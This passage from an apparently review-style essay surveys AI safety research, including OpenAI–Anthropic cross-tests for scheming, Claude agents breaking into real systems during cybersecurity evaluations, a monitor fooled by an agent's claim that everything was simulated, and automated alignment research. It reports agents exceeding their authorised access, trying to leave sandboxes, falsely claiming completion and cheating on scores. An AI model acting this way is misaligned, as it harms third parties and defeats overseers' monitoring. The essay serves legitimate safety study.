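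Some projects aim at one of these standards directly. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing the objective. Because Anthropic knew the answer, it could tell whether a team was wrong, which is very hard when researchers look for hidden goals in an ordinary model. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, a free tool that makes tests of behaviour easier to repeat. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the program writes scenarios and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. Its developers checked its scores against people's judgements and published results for 16 models.

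A repeatable test can still be far from anything that agents do in practice, so cases involving the companies' own models are more informative.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models.

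In one set of tests, models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. On one of the tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, so the models seem to have differed mainly in how often they guessed.

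OpenAI also used 13 agent scenarios, built with the evaluator Apollo Research, to look for scheming. In one, an agent gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. At both companies, reasoning models had the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. The two companies' rates were almost the same, although most of the scenarios came from a search for situations in which OpenAI's smaller reasoning models misbehaved.

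The models' written reasoning differed more. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so explicitly. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying while doing much the same thing. A monitor that looked for open admissions could therefore work well on one company's agents and badly on the other's, and a company testing only its own models might not discover this.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI replied that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, so the exercise confirmed known failures more than it uncovered new ones. It also tested OpenAI's models on subjects that OpenAI's own tests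 had neglected, such as whistleblowing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test.

Much of this required only access to the models, since OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface. By cooperating, the companies could also test with relaxed safeguards and run their private tests on each other's models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later tested models from six developers and found agents that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, although none of the researchers listed a developer other than Anthropic as an employer. An outside body can also test a model before release if the developer allows it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* includes results for an unreleased version of Claude Opus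 4.5.

Cooperation between competitors is also fragile. Techzine reports that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its models, though both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise.

### What four incidents revealed about agents' reasoning

A year later, agents broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident nine days earlier, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to search their records too.

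Anthropic first thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models often wrote in their reasoning. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case and largely withdrew this explanation. It instead attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

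The incidents gave researchers a way to tell whether an agent's stated reasons for a harmful action are what lead it to act, which theory alone could not settle. An agent might attack because it sincerely believes the target is fake, or it might adopt that belief because it lets the attack continue, and these two cases call for different solutions.

The most worrying case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so once it had a plan.

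Next, Anthropic edited the record just before a key decision and let the model continue from there. When the edits made it more obvious that the internet was real, the model mentioned this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of the edited replays, roughly as often as without the edits. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

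Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in its own incident that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, reducing the share of replays in which the model engaged the target from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearer rules would therefore have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 also needed training to take contrary evidence seriously.

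Even clear rules can lose their effect as an agent works. A reminder of which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Safety instructions given at the start of a day-long task may therefore weaken as the task goes on.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reads records of agents' work and flags dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent claimed that everything was simulated and the monitor treated it as simulated too. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning wouldn't work in every case, since in another incident the monitor flagged the behaviour only because the agent had written that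 it was causing harm. This is strong evidence of grounding, because a plausible safety method failed on a real agent and the failure showed what a better version would have to handle. Anthropic was still working on that version in September.

Anthropic did poorly at finding failures early. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A later scan of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

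Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations and added them to its standard pre-release tests. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The other was an ordinary programming or data task that the agent couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its test environment |
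|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. In the hacking exercise, however, both took harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It is unclear how much this matters, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that caused severe harm had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

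OpenAI built a similar test after its own incident. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop is encouraging, but a model can do well on a test inspired by a famous incident and still fail in a situation nobody has thought of.

The Anthropic assessment also describes a decision that favored usability over safety. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic later took a copy of the model from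 midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such exercises. This copy scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

Much of this research needed more than access to a model. Outsiders can study the Mythos 5 record, which Anthropic published, but they could not have searched the company's private records or retrained the model. Outsiders can get more access without working there. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to records and to employees who may share confidential information. Independence matters here because Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on language models to classify their behaviour.

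### AI agents as alignment researchers

Capable agents can also do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method scored 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents did better than human researchers on the same problem.

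*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

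The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 60% and reaches 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap. They combined these results using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of about 32%, while the ordinary average is 43%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

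The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had just learned the quirks of their tests. Anthropic has released the software so that others can check.

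The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while Anthropic reports an average of 20% for six researchers' ideas. But this compares the agents' best methods with typical human ideas. The best human idea closed far more than 20% of the gap, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20%.

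The human researchers also couldn't see their results and try again, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure, agents searching for promising methods and people refining them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

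The claim that the methods preserved general capabilities is also weak. The study rejected a method only if it clearly damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were.

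A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported as its best. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions, so it might not work as well on agents that hide their intentions.

Almost anyone with a graphics processor could have run the main experiment, because the agent was on sale and the small models were public. A second experiment needed access that only Anthropic could give. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its method,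 which probably inflated the 65% score.

### Problems that come with a score

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. The agents' success therefore doesn't show that they could find a neglected danger or decide which problem matters most.

*TASTE* suggests that agents are much worse at this kind of judgement. Models chose between two proposals for AI safety research, and the benchmark scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The worst models scored about 41%, and most were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

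Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs right in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. The team found some evidence that when proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

Even the researchers' answers are an imperfect standard. Their agreement rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed proposals in pairs and the team kept only judgements they felt strongly about, and then to 77% after the team removed close calls. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model had too little chance to think or look things up. So the benchmark is better evidence that models' preferences differ from safety researchers' than that they are worse.

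Safety researchers benefited here from contact with each other, which sometimes showed that one of them had misread a proposal. They didn't need capabilities researchers, and ordinary access to the models was enough for testing.

Together, these studies give safety researchers a reason to prefer problems whose solutions can be scored. Five agents working in parallel can try about 150 solutions to such a problem in two days, while a theorist studying how to supervise systems more capable than people may have no task to give them. But working with real agents can also reveal problems that nobody was scoring. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, but afterwards it built a test for the problem. The test makes progress easier, but it could also draw attention away from whatever the next incident would reveal.

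Scores can also mislead people about the problem they are meant to represent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the intent of an alignment task when told to raise a score. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

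### Automating capabilities research at the same time

The main objection to automated alignment research is that the same agents can do capabilities research. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' software with mathematics benchmarks and leave much of the rest unchanged. Capabilities researchers may benefit more than alignment researchers. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some alignment failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

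Suppose that building a dangerous system and learning to align it would each take people ten years. Agents then speed up tenfold any work that a computer can score, but don't help with the rest. If 80% of capabilities work can be scored, the system arrives after 2.8 years. If only 50% of alignment work can be scored, alignment takes 5.5 years, so it is finished 2.7 years after the system arrives instead of at the same time.

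But if alignment researchers refuse to use agents and capabilities researchers carry on, the gap is 7.2 years. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives roughly this reply in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. Human researchers are slow and few, so if alignment turns out to need a lot of work quickly, the alternative to automation is to hold back capabilities a great deal. The reply is strong if companies are going to automate capabilities research anyway. It is weaker as a defence of building and publishing new tools for automated research, since these might help cause that automation. Large developers probably have similar tools already, but Ngo warns against this kind of convenient guess about what others would do.

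Carlsmith also responds to the worry that agents can do only the part of the work that can be measured. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he suggests starting with experiments, whose results people can check more easily, and using them to develop better ways to supervise agents and detect deception. People could then trust agents with questions that are harder to check.

It is hard to know when to trust safety research done by agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive anyone, just by making mistakes that people fail to notice. The forum version adds that these mistakes may be correlated, because the agents share training data, methods and often the same underlying model. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the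 tests fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time, but if agents designed them with the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as 10%.
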